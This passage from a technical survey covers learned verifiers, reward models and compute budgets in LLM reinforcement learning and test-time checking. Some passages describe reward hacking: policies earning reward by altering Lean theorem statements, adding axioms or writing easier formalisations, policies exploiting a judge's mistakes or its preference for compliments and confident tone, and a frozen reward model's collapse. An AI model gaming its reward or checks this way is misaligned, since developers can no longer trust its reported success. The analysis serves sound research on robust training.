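When problems have known final answers, an answer key can be used to train the policy and the verifier together. *RL Tango* (2025) does this with two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives an overall verdict. It earns a reward when that verdict agrees with the answer key. The policy earns a reward when its final answer matches the key, plus a smaller one based on the verifier's step marks. The verifier is updated once for every three policy updates.

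At first the verifier tended to collapse into rejecting everything, which could earn a high reward because most solutions early in training were wrong. The researchers fixed this by weighting correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 10 solutions in 100 are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one.

After 200 policy updates, the joint system averaged 46.1% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. It matched the GRPO run's final accuracy after 60 policy updates.

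An ablation tested whether both models had to keep learning. The task was to take the last letter of each word in a list and join the letters, so a program could check every step. When the researchers froze the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, its inaccurate step marks held the policy back for the first 20 updates, and the policy ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier. When they froze the policy instead, the verifier soon stopped improving. Each model did best when both were trained.

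The answer key constrains the verifier's overall verdict but not its step marks. In the earlier chocolate problem, a false cancellation led to the right answer. A verifier that rejected that solution would lose reward, so this training can teach it to overlook such steps. This may be one reason the verifier scored only 43.9 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, while the Qwen team's process reward model of the same size, trained on step labels, scored 73.5. Reducing the weight of the step marks from 10% to 0.1% during GRPO training limits the damage, because by the end nearly all of the reward comes from the answer key.

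*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the learned verifier a larger role, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to supply the policy's whole reward. The reward model takes the reference answer as input, and every training step updates it on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is a rollout that a rule-based checker has accepted, and the wrong one is a version of that rollout that another model has deliberately made incorrect.

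This relies on the rule-based checker being more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, so they make reliable training examples. It accepted only 63% of all correct answers, but the reward model can recognise correct answers that the rules miss. The negative examples are less certain, because the system uses the same checker to confirm that an answer is wrong, and 28% of the answers it rejected on the test set were correct.

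The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Reward model with continual updates | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy collapsed after about 120 steps, just as its reward jumped to nearly 1. With continual updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout, so the updates probably corrected errors on the policy's latest answers, which the test didn't contain.

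The updated reward model beat the rule-based checker by only about half a point, so on these tasks co-training mostly fixed a problem that the learned reward model had introduced. Co-training would be more valuable on tasks where rules can confirm some good answers but not most of them. Hong and colleagues did not test such tasks, and neither they nor the RL Tango team tried training without the answer key. The closest evidence comes from the self-training experiments described earlier. In those experiments, models learned only from answers they had approved themselves, and the generation-verification gap almost vanished within three rounds.

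### A policy that grades itself

Creative writing and other open-ended requests have no answer key to train the verifier against. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it had the model compare pairs of its own answers to such requests using a set of rubrics, and the model's preferences supplied the reward. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept updating the model's grading on new rollouts from tasks with checkable results. It expected better judgment on those tasks to carry over to open-ended requests.

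The evidence is mixed on whether judgment learned from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Among the reward models described earlier, one trained only on code also beat a general-purpose reward model on chat questions. But judges built on models with stronger maths reasoning were slightly worse at judging chat. Checkable tasks also can't correct every bias that a model has both when it writes and when it grades. For example, maths problems won't reveal that it favours an overconfident tone in both roles.

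Moonshot acknowledged a bias of this kind. Its rubrics banned opening compliments and passages explaining why the answer was good, since both could raise a judge's score without improving the answer. But the rubrics also discouraged hedging, and Moonshot warned that this could favour confident answers to uncertain questions. In July 2025, users' blind votes ranked Kimi K2 first among open models. That ranking reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of self-grading, and Moonshot reported no run without the checkable tasks.

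Two papers from October 2026 suggest other ways to keep a grader reliable on open-ended agent tasks. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples before using it, and each repair must also pass the cases collected so far. The reward is then frozen during use. The paper's tests include using the frozen reward to choose among candidate results, which puts less optimization pressure on a grader than long training does. The collapse of Cooper's frozen reward model therefore doesn't contradict this design.

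*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) revises the rubrics together with the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Its judge must assess each criterion without guessing whether the run succeeded, and must quote the exact action that broke a criterion. This makes a general impression of success less likely to influence every verdict. If the judge reaches its verdicts independently of the outcome, developers can also compare them with the outcome to check whether a criterion matters.

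### Verifiers that need not improve

In formal mathematics, the verifier can stay the same however capable the policy becomes. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean applies the same rules to a school exercise and a research theorem. Unlike an AI judge, the checker doesn't become more likely to accept an invalid proof as proofs get more sophisticated, and it can't learn the policy's errors.

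Several groups have used proof checkers to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Systems that write formal proofs have also matched the best prose results in at least one competition. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a formal system, solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, as many as their own model, which writes proofs in prose.

Newer work extends the method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean for process rewards, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses it to supervise the checking of proofs written in ordinary language. For code, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to formal verification, which aims to prove that a program meets its specification. Unlike unit tests, which cover only a few inputs, such a proof covers every input the specification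 allows.

In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, along with six papers that it attributes to an internal AI model. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof that a counterexample exists, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. The papers also argue for broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean theorem does not cover these and specialists have only begun to examine them.

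Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, as its manual points out. Suppose someone formalises a problem about a number $n$ and accidentally requires $n$ to be both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it is true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. People therefore still have to read the statement. For the Poincaré result, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the theorem negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. The audit has not yet checked every definition in the roughly 328,000 lines of Lean, but an odd definition can change what the theorem means only if the statement depends on it. The statement takes only a few lines and is built from general concepts such as manifolds and smooth equivalence.

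A training system has to protect the statement from the policy as well, because the policy could otherwise earn its reward by changing the theorem, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a step unproved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce formal proofs, covers whether a proof uses only the standard axioms and whether it proves what its author claims. A program can check the axioms and confirm that the policy hasn't altered a statement that a person wrote. But if the policy also translates problems into Lean, it can earn rewards by writing statements that are easier than the originals. A person or another fallible model then has to judge the translations.

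## How should compute be split between solving and checking when a model answers?

On a small compute budget, spending nearly all of it on solving and taking the most common final answer usually works best. Written checks by a model as large as the solver improve results enough to justify their compute only on large budgets, and mostly on hard problems. A verifier much smaller than the solver is worth using at smaller budgets because it adds little compute.

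### The cost of the checks

In self-consistency, a model samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer. A generative verifier can instead check each solution several times, and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems. The solver was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the verifier was a fine-tuned copy of it. With 32 checks per solution, verification matched the accuracy of self-consistency while using a quarter as many solutions.

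That makes checking look efficient, but it ignores the cost of the checks. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations for each token it writes. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where one unit is the cost of one solution. Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for this verifier, because they allowed it 2,048 tokens per check and the solver 1,024 per solution. The table shows four ways to spend about 260 units.

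| Checks per solution | Cost of each solution with its checks | Solutions within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 260 |
| 1 | 3 | 86 |
| 8 | 17 | 15 |
| 32 | 65 | 4 |

By this formula, a quarter as many solutions with 32 checks each cost about 16 times as much as the vote they match.

Singhi and colleagues tried up to 256 solutions and 32 checks per solution. Self-consistency was more accurate at low budgets, and the verifier needed 8 times the compute to match it. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions, while the verifier eventually beat its best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. The next table shows the same comparison for other models and tasks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In every case, the same model wrote and checked the solutions.

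| Model | Verifier | Task | Compute to draw level | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
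| QwQ-32B | prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting won at low budgets in all six comparisons, so that finding is fairly secure. The sizes of the gains are less certain because the researchers used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, and a 2.5% gain on GPQA amounts to fewer than two questions. They also based $\lambda$ on token limits instead of measured lengths, so voting's real advantage would be smaller if the checks were shorter than assumed.

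### How fast solutions and checks should grow

A budget large enough for written checks has to cover both solutions and checks. With too few solutions, none may be correct, and with too few checks, the verifier may not pick out the correct one. Singhi and colleagues estimated the best balance with a method that other researchers had used to divide training compute between model size and data:

1. They fixed the number of solutions, increased the number of checks, and plotted accuracy against total cost.
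2. They repeated this for other numbers of solutions and smoothed the curves.
3. At each budget, they found the highest curve, which gave the best number of solutions, $S_{\text{opt}}$.
4. They fitted a power law, $S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^a$.
5. They then did the same for the number of checks, which gave $V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^b$.

The last two columns show what the fitted laws imply for a budget ten times as large.

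| Model | a | b | Increase in solutions | Increase in checks per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× | 2.5× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× | 2.1× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× | 2.7× |

The researchers conclude that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks, meaning that $a$ should be 1.5 to 2 times $b$, although the ratio for Qwen is 2.3. The laws give rates of growth but no starting point, so a developer still has to find a good balance at one budget by experiment.

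### When checking pays off sooner

Checking helps most when correct answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and 20% make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer. With enough solutions, self-consistency will choose the wrong answer. Now suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of those with the common mistake, and only accepted solutions are counted. The right answer then gets votes from 4.5% of all solutions and the wrong one from 2%, so the right answer wins. If the verifier accepted more than 22.5% of the solutions with the common mistake, the wrong answer would win again. Singhi and colleagues found that their verifier gave a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting on the hardest MATH problems.

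The quality of the verifier also matters. The fine-tuned Llama verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted copy of the same model with as little as a sixteenth of the compute.

A verifier also helps more if its mistakes differ from the solver's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the solutions a verifier accepted, a form of the generation-verification gap. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by a model from another family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1% to 2% of Llama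 3's and Qwen2.5's. The measure leaves out the compute used for checking, so it shows which verifier to choose but not how much compute to give it.

Voting doesn't work for tasks like writing proofs or essays, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Choosing among them requires some kind of verifier. When an answer must meet several criteria, running a fixed number of checks for each can waste compute. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which candidate to check next, and on which criterion.

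### Verifiers smaller than the solver

The compute figures above are for a verifier that is as large as the solver and writes out its reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead used a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute and less than two seconds to about 24 minutes of solving. Heimdall, the verifier trained by Shi and Jin, used over 50% more compute to write one check of each solution than the solver used to produce the solutions.

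The researchers used the scores to weight the votes. Suppose five solutions give answer A and score 0.3 each, four give B and score 0.6 each, and one gives C and scores 0.9. A plain vote picks A, and taking the highest-scoring solution gives C. The weighted vote picks B, because its scores add up to 2.4, against 1.5 for A and 0.9 for C. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
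|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |

On both AIME tests, selecting answers by the small verifier's scores alone did worse than a plain vote, but combining the scores with the vote did better than the vote alone. Using the extra 2% of compute to generate more solutions would have added less than one vote per problem. On AIME 2025, methods that combined the small verifier's scores with the vote beat Heimdall at budgets below about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is enough for about 34 solutions with the small verifier, or 8 or 9 with two Heimdall checks each. At higher budgets, Heimdall did better.

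A small verifier can also determine when the solver stops. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter verifier scored two solutions from a 32-billion-parameter solver, and the solver produced more only if the verifier rejected both. On AIME 2025, this used 75% as many tokens as self-consistency. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that its method saves compute overall when the verifier is small relative to the solver, as with its 19-million-parameter probe.

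### Combining many weak verifiers

A developer can also build a small verifier from many larger ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 publicly available reward models and AI judges of up to 72 billion parameters each. The accuracy of these models varies widely, so a plain average gives the less accurate ones too much influence.

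Weaver converts each score into an acceptance or a rejection and drops verifiers that give nearly every solution the same verdict. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the solutions is correct, and that verifier $i$ accepts correct solutions at a rate $a_i$ and wrong ones at a rate $b_i$. If the verifiers' errors are independent, verifiers $i$ and $j$ both accept a solution with probability

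$$\pi\, a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\, b_i b_j$$

Weaver fits the rates to the observed agreement across all pairs. It needs labels for only a few questions, which it uses to estimate $\pi$ and set the acceptance thresholds. The rates then determine how much each verdict counts. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, its acceptance triples the odds that a solution is correct. If the rates are 60% and 50%, its acceptance raises the odds by only a fifth.

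With 100 solutions per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% on four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. Self-consistency averaged 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Weaver also raised an 8-billion-parameter solver from 57.2% to 70.0% using only verifiers no larger than the solver. That result nearly matched self-consistency with the 70-billion-parameter solver. The gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers, partly because the verifiers shared errors on hard questions.

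However, solving and checking one question with the full set took about 35 times as much compute as solving alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA-Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57% to the compute for solving, which cut total compute by about 97%. The paper's headline reduction of 99.97% covers only the compute for checking. The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so a developer might have to run the full set again for each new kind of task.

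### Checking only some answers

Another way to save compute is to check only the answers that seem to need it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests this with a system called SEVRA. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model makes a first attempt, and a small classifier predicts whether checking would correct it. If so, the same model checks its answer and may change it. The table compares this with checking every answer and with allowing a longer first attempt. Token counts are averages per problem.

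| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0 | 4,313 | 93.4 | 1,180 |
| The same, then check every answer | 75.5 | 8,125 | 93.4 | 2,932 |
| The same, then check selectively | 76.3 | 7,104 | 94.5 | 1,335 |
| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0 | 5,124 | 94.5 | 1,157 |

Selective checking took 13% fewer tokens than checking everything on MATH-500 and 54% fewer on GSM8K. But it took 39% more tokens on MATH-500 and 15% more on GSM8K than a single attempt with a higher token limit, which was about as accurate. Many first attempts had failed only because they ran out of tokens, and a higher limit fixes that directly.

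Unnecessary checks can also make answers worse. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Dip and colleagues advise developers to tune the length of the first attempt before adding selective checks.

*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) divides compute between sampling more solutions and running more checks. The system samples two solutions, has an 8-billion-parameter judge score them, and samples up to six more if the answers disagree or the scores are low. A 14-billion-parameter judge then checks the four most promising. The researchers measured compute by weighting each token by the size of the model that processed it.

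| Method | Accuracy | Weighted tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 75.7 | 94 |
| Vote with early stopping | 83.5 | 333 |
| CoBa, medium setting | 82.9 | 392 |
| Vote of 8 | 84.5 | 768 |
| CoBa, strong setting | 85.1 | 630 |
| Vote of 16 | 85.1 | 1,533 |

CoBa's strong setting used 59% less compute than a vote over 16 solutions, but only 18% less than a vote over 8, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the vote over 8. Its medium setting was less accurate and used more compute than a rule that stopped sampling early. The paper doesn't really test a longer first attempt, because its "fixed long" baseline reuses the single solution from the first row of its results table.

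### Why training is different

When a model answers a question, a verifier's mistake can spoil only that answer, but in training the update makes the rewarded mistake more likely to recur. A small verifier that is safe in a weighted vote may therefore be unsafe as a reward. In experiments by Montgomery and colleagues, choosing the solution with the highest score gained little from additional solutions and eventually got worse, while the weighted vote kept improving. A policy trained on the scores alone would lack the vote's protection. Adding the vote to the reward could also backfire, because a policy rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer would learn to repeat its most common mistakes.

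Selective checking is also harder to use in training. A system choosing an answer needs to score only the leading candidates, but GRPO compares all the rollouts in a group, so it needs a score for each one.

Repeated checks may also help less in training, because they mainly reduce random error, and training already averages out much of it over many updates.

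## How should a training budget be split between rollouts, updates and reward evaluation?

Nobody has found a generally best split, and in the most direct comparison so far, the split made little measurable difference to final accuracy. The compute needed for scoring varies widely, from almost none for an exact checker to potentially more than the rollouts and updates combined for a large judge. Collecting several verdicts per answer is worthwhile only if the judge is inconsistent and each extra verdict takes little compute.

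### The cost of one rollout

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute of a training run into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}$$

Search is the generation of rollouts, learning is the updating of the policy, and reward is the scoring. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes a rollout of 8,000 tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter judge reads it and writes 2,000 tokens of its own. At about two operations per parameter for each token read or written, and three times as many for each token in an update, the costs are:

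- **Search:** 2 × 8 billion × 8,000, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations (11% of the total).
- **Learning:** three times as much, or 3.8 × 10¹⁴ (33%).
- **Reward:** 2 × 32 billion × 10,000, or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ (56%).

The next table changes only the scoring.

| Scoring method | Operations for scoring (10¹⁴) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion judge, one verdict | 6.4 | 56% |
| The same, reading only a final answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.9 | 27% |
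| 32-billion judge, eight verdicts, rereading each time | 51.2 | 91% |
| 32-billion judge, eight verdicts, reading once | 15.4 | 75% |
| 8-billion judge, one verdict | 1.6 | 24% |
| 4-billion judge, one verdict | 0.8 | 14% |
| Exact checker | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Reading accounts for 80% of the judge's operations in the first row. A system can cache the results, so the judge needs to read each answer only once to give several verdicts on it, whether they repeat the same judgment or cover different rubric criteria. With a single verdict per answer, caching only avoids rereading text that different answers share, such as the question and the rubric.

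If the judge has $k$ times as many parameters as the policy and writes $w$ tokens for each token it reads, its share of the total is

$$\frac{k(1+w)}{4 + k(1+w)}$$

When a policy grades its own rollouts, $k = 1$, so with the same token counts grading takes 24% of the compute, regardless of the policy's size. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

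### Operations are a poor guide to time

A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so writing takes far more time per operation. A scalar reward model the same size as the policy performs as many operations to read a rollout as the policy did to write it. But because such reward models only read, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes the time they take as negligible.

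Rollouts also take a larger share of the time than of the operations. With an exact checker, the formula assigns them a quarter of the operations. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the longer of two reinforcement learning stages, generation took 81% of the time per step for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts policy. The larger policy's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and held up the rest. In the shorter stage, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) likewise found that generation dominated time and energy when the Olmo 3 models trained on checkable tasks.

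A judge that reasons also has to generate text. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the fixed GPU split with the highest throughput for each of four policy and judge pairs. The table compares the judge's share of the GPUs with its share of the operations, assuming the judge writes as many tokens as it reads.

| Policy parameters (billions) | Judge parameters (billions) | GPUs for rollouts, judging, updates | Judge's share of GPUs | Judge's share of operations |
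|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | 8, 8, 16 | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | 30 (3 active) | 12, 12, 8 | 38% | 18% |
| 32 | 30 (3 active) | 16, 16, 32 | 25% | 4% |
| 72 | 122 (10 active) | 32, 32, 64 | 25% | 6% |

The two shares are largely unrelated. The GPU figures may be rough, since rollouts and judging get the same number of GPUs in every split.

Any fixed division also wastes hardware, because the work changes within each step. At the start there are no finished rollouts to judge, and near the end only a few slow ones remain. Zhao and colleagues built PivotRL, a system that moves GPUs between the three jobs within seconds. It processed 1.5 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as the fixed divisions. In a test of whether this affected learning, it reached the same accuracy in about 30 hours, while the fixed divisions took more than 50.

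### What happens when the budget is fixed

Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems with GRPO, under three matched compute budgets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each prompt had two rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer training steps. With one of the LoRA settings, the middle budget covered 100 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 50 for the 3-billion and 21 for the 7-billion.

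They then compared five kinds of reward on the 3-billion-parameter policy. Three were rules: a check of the final answer, the same check with points for format, and a version with partial credit. The other two scored the reasoning, one with a low-compute stand-in for a process reward model and the other with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The table gives the share of compute used for updates in the run with the highest training reward, and the best combined accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

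| Reward | Update share at highest training reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.72 | 70.8 |
| Final answer and format | 0.72 | 69.8 |
| Partial credit | 0.72 | 70.2 |
| Stand-in process reward | 0.45 | 70.8 |
| 7-billion process reward model | 0.44 | 71.4 |

The share of compute spent on updates falls from 0.72 to 0.44 with process rewards mostly because the reward model's own compute is added to the total. In the paper's compute formulas, a LoRA update takes at least 85% as much compute as a full one. If a full update takes three times as much compute as reading the same tokens, and the policy trains on every token it generates, updates take 72% of the compute with no reward model and 43% with a 7-billion-parameter one, regardless of what the policy learns. Leaving out the reward model's compute, the split between rollouts and updates is 28 to 72 in both cases. Wilhelm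 and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean process rewards need less learning.

The differences in accuracy are also small. The best and worst rewards differ by 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 test questions, and the sampling error on each score is about two points. The best allocation depended on the measure. Final accuracy was usually highest in the runs with the most updates, while a separate judge of reasoning quality rated a middle setting highest.

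Wilhelm and Kao don't claim to have found an update share that is best in general. They used one model family, one algorithm, LoRA and few random seeds. In their experiments on policy size, guessing the average training reward gave better predictions than using the update share. They also used only two rollouts per prompt, far fewer than most large runs, so their results offer little guidance on how to divide a budget with 16 rollouts per prompt.

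### More rollouts or more votes?

A developer with a noisy judge can spend extra compute on more rollouts or on more verdicts for each one. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers to a prompt varies with variance $a$, and repeated verdicts on the same answer vary with variance $j$. Generating a rollout and training on it costs $c_s$, and each verdict costs $c_v$. With $n$ rollouts and $m$ votes on each, the variance of the average score is

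$$\frac{1}{n}\left(a + \frac{j}{m}\right)$$

The cost is $n(c_s + m c_v)$, so a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_s + m c_v)$ rollouts. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(a + \frac{j}{m}\right)(c_s + m c_v) = \frac{1}{B}\left(a c_s + j c_v + a c_v m + \frac{j c_s}{m}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with the number of votes and the other shrinks, and the sum is lowest when $a c_v = j c_s / m^2$. The best number of votes is therefore

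$$m = \sqrt{\frac{j\, c_s}{a\, c_v}}$$

The budget has dropped out, so a developer with more compute should buy more rollouts and keep the number of votes the same.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for answers and 0.3 for verdicts, so $a = 0.04$ and $j = 0.09$. In the earlier example, a rollout and its update take 5.12 units of 10¹⁴ operations, and a verdict from the 32-billion-parameter judge takes 6.4. The formula then gives 1.3 as the best number of votes per answer. If the judge reads each answer only once, the 5.12 units for reading count toward the rollout, each extra verdict takes 1.28, and the best number rises to 4.2. The table shows the variance for the same total compute, scaled so that one vote equals 100.

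| Votes per rollout | Rereading for every vote | Reading once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 102 | 73 |
| 4 | 128 | 64 |
| 8 | 193 | 70 |

Averaging several votes from a judge doesn't remove systematic error, and with GRPO it can increase that error's effect on training. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of every answer that opens with a compliment. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Averaging reduces the random part of that standard deviation but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the bonus becomes a larger share of the advantage.

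The formula also undervalues rollouts, because it counts them only as a way to reduce noise. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, going from 16 rollouts to 32 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 28% to 48%. Extra votes on the original 16 would leave that chance at 28%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses part of the budget on a trial to estimate how much the rewards for each prompt vary, then uses those estimates to decide which prompts should get more of the remaining rollouts.

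*RRC* (2026) provides some direct evidence that extra judge computation is not enough by itself. The paper proposes rewards based on rankings of the policy's answers, which take more judge computation than the baseline. The researchers reached their conclusion after giving the baseline the same amount of judge computation.

### What developers disclose

Several developers of open models have published the sizes of the reward models they use for open-ended requests. The table gives parameters in billions, with active parameters in brackets.

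| Policy | Policy size | Kind of reward model | Reward model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade experiment | 7 | Scalar | up to 72 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 (3) | Judge comparing two answers | 235 (22) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 (55) | Judge comparing two answers | 550 (55) |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 (32) | The policy itself, with rubrics | 1,043 (32) |

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the sizes for Kimi K2. NVIDIA has released the judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and a FriendliAI model summary describes that judge as a fine-tuned version of the policy. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers. Zhao and colleagues list GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers use generative reward models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Small policies can thus have judges several times their size, but a much bigger judge may not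 exist for the largest policies, so developers use the policy or a copy of it as the judge.

The *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report gives enough detail to estimate how much compute judging takes. The judge has about seven times as many active parameters as the policy, and at each step the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The developers instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16. If a comparison uses as many tokens as a rollout, the circular arrangement lowers the judge's share of compute from about 93% to 65%.

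The judge compared only the final answers, so each comparison took less compute. But the policy's reasoning then grew longer rapidly, so rollouts and updates took more. A reward adjustment that favoured shorter reasoning and answers within each group cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

Judging can also use most of the hardware. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library, includes a set-up with 24 GPUs for the judge and 8 for the policy's rollouts and updates. Judging was still the main bottleneck in this set-up, which the developers call extreme.

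Building the reward model also takes compute, which the three-part formula leaves out. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one process reward model that needed 18 hours on four GPUs to prepare its training data and 28 GPU-hours to train. Large general-purpose reward models and those trained by reinforcement learning usually take more compute, according to the survey.

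OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagship models or the reward models used to train them. They also don't say how much of their training compute goes to scoring or how many times they judge each answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the most capable models depend on larger judges, more judging or better exact checkers.

### Cheaper ways to score

A program can score the clear cases first and leave the rest to an AI judge. Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so the judge needs to score only the answers they reject. The saving depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, and the rules accept 86% of those and no wrong ones. The judge still has to score the other 742, so its compute falls by only about a quarter.

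Those 742 rollouts are also nearly all wrong. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it accepts 40 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, so almost half of the rewards it adds are mistakes. A policy can exploit these mistakes, as happened with the fine-tuned checker that Huang and colleagues ran after their rules.

For code, Zhu and colleagues also run the exact check first. A program gives a reward of 0 to any response that lacks a single, complete block of code or has a syntax error. The scalar reward model scores the rest, and the system converts its score $z$ to $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which is always positive. Broken code can therefore never earn more than valid code, even if the reward model would have given it a high score.

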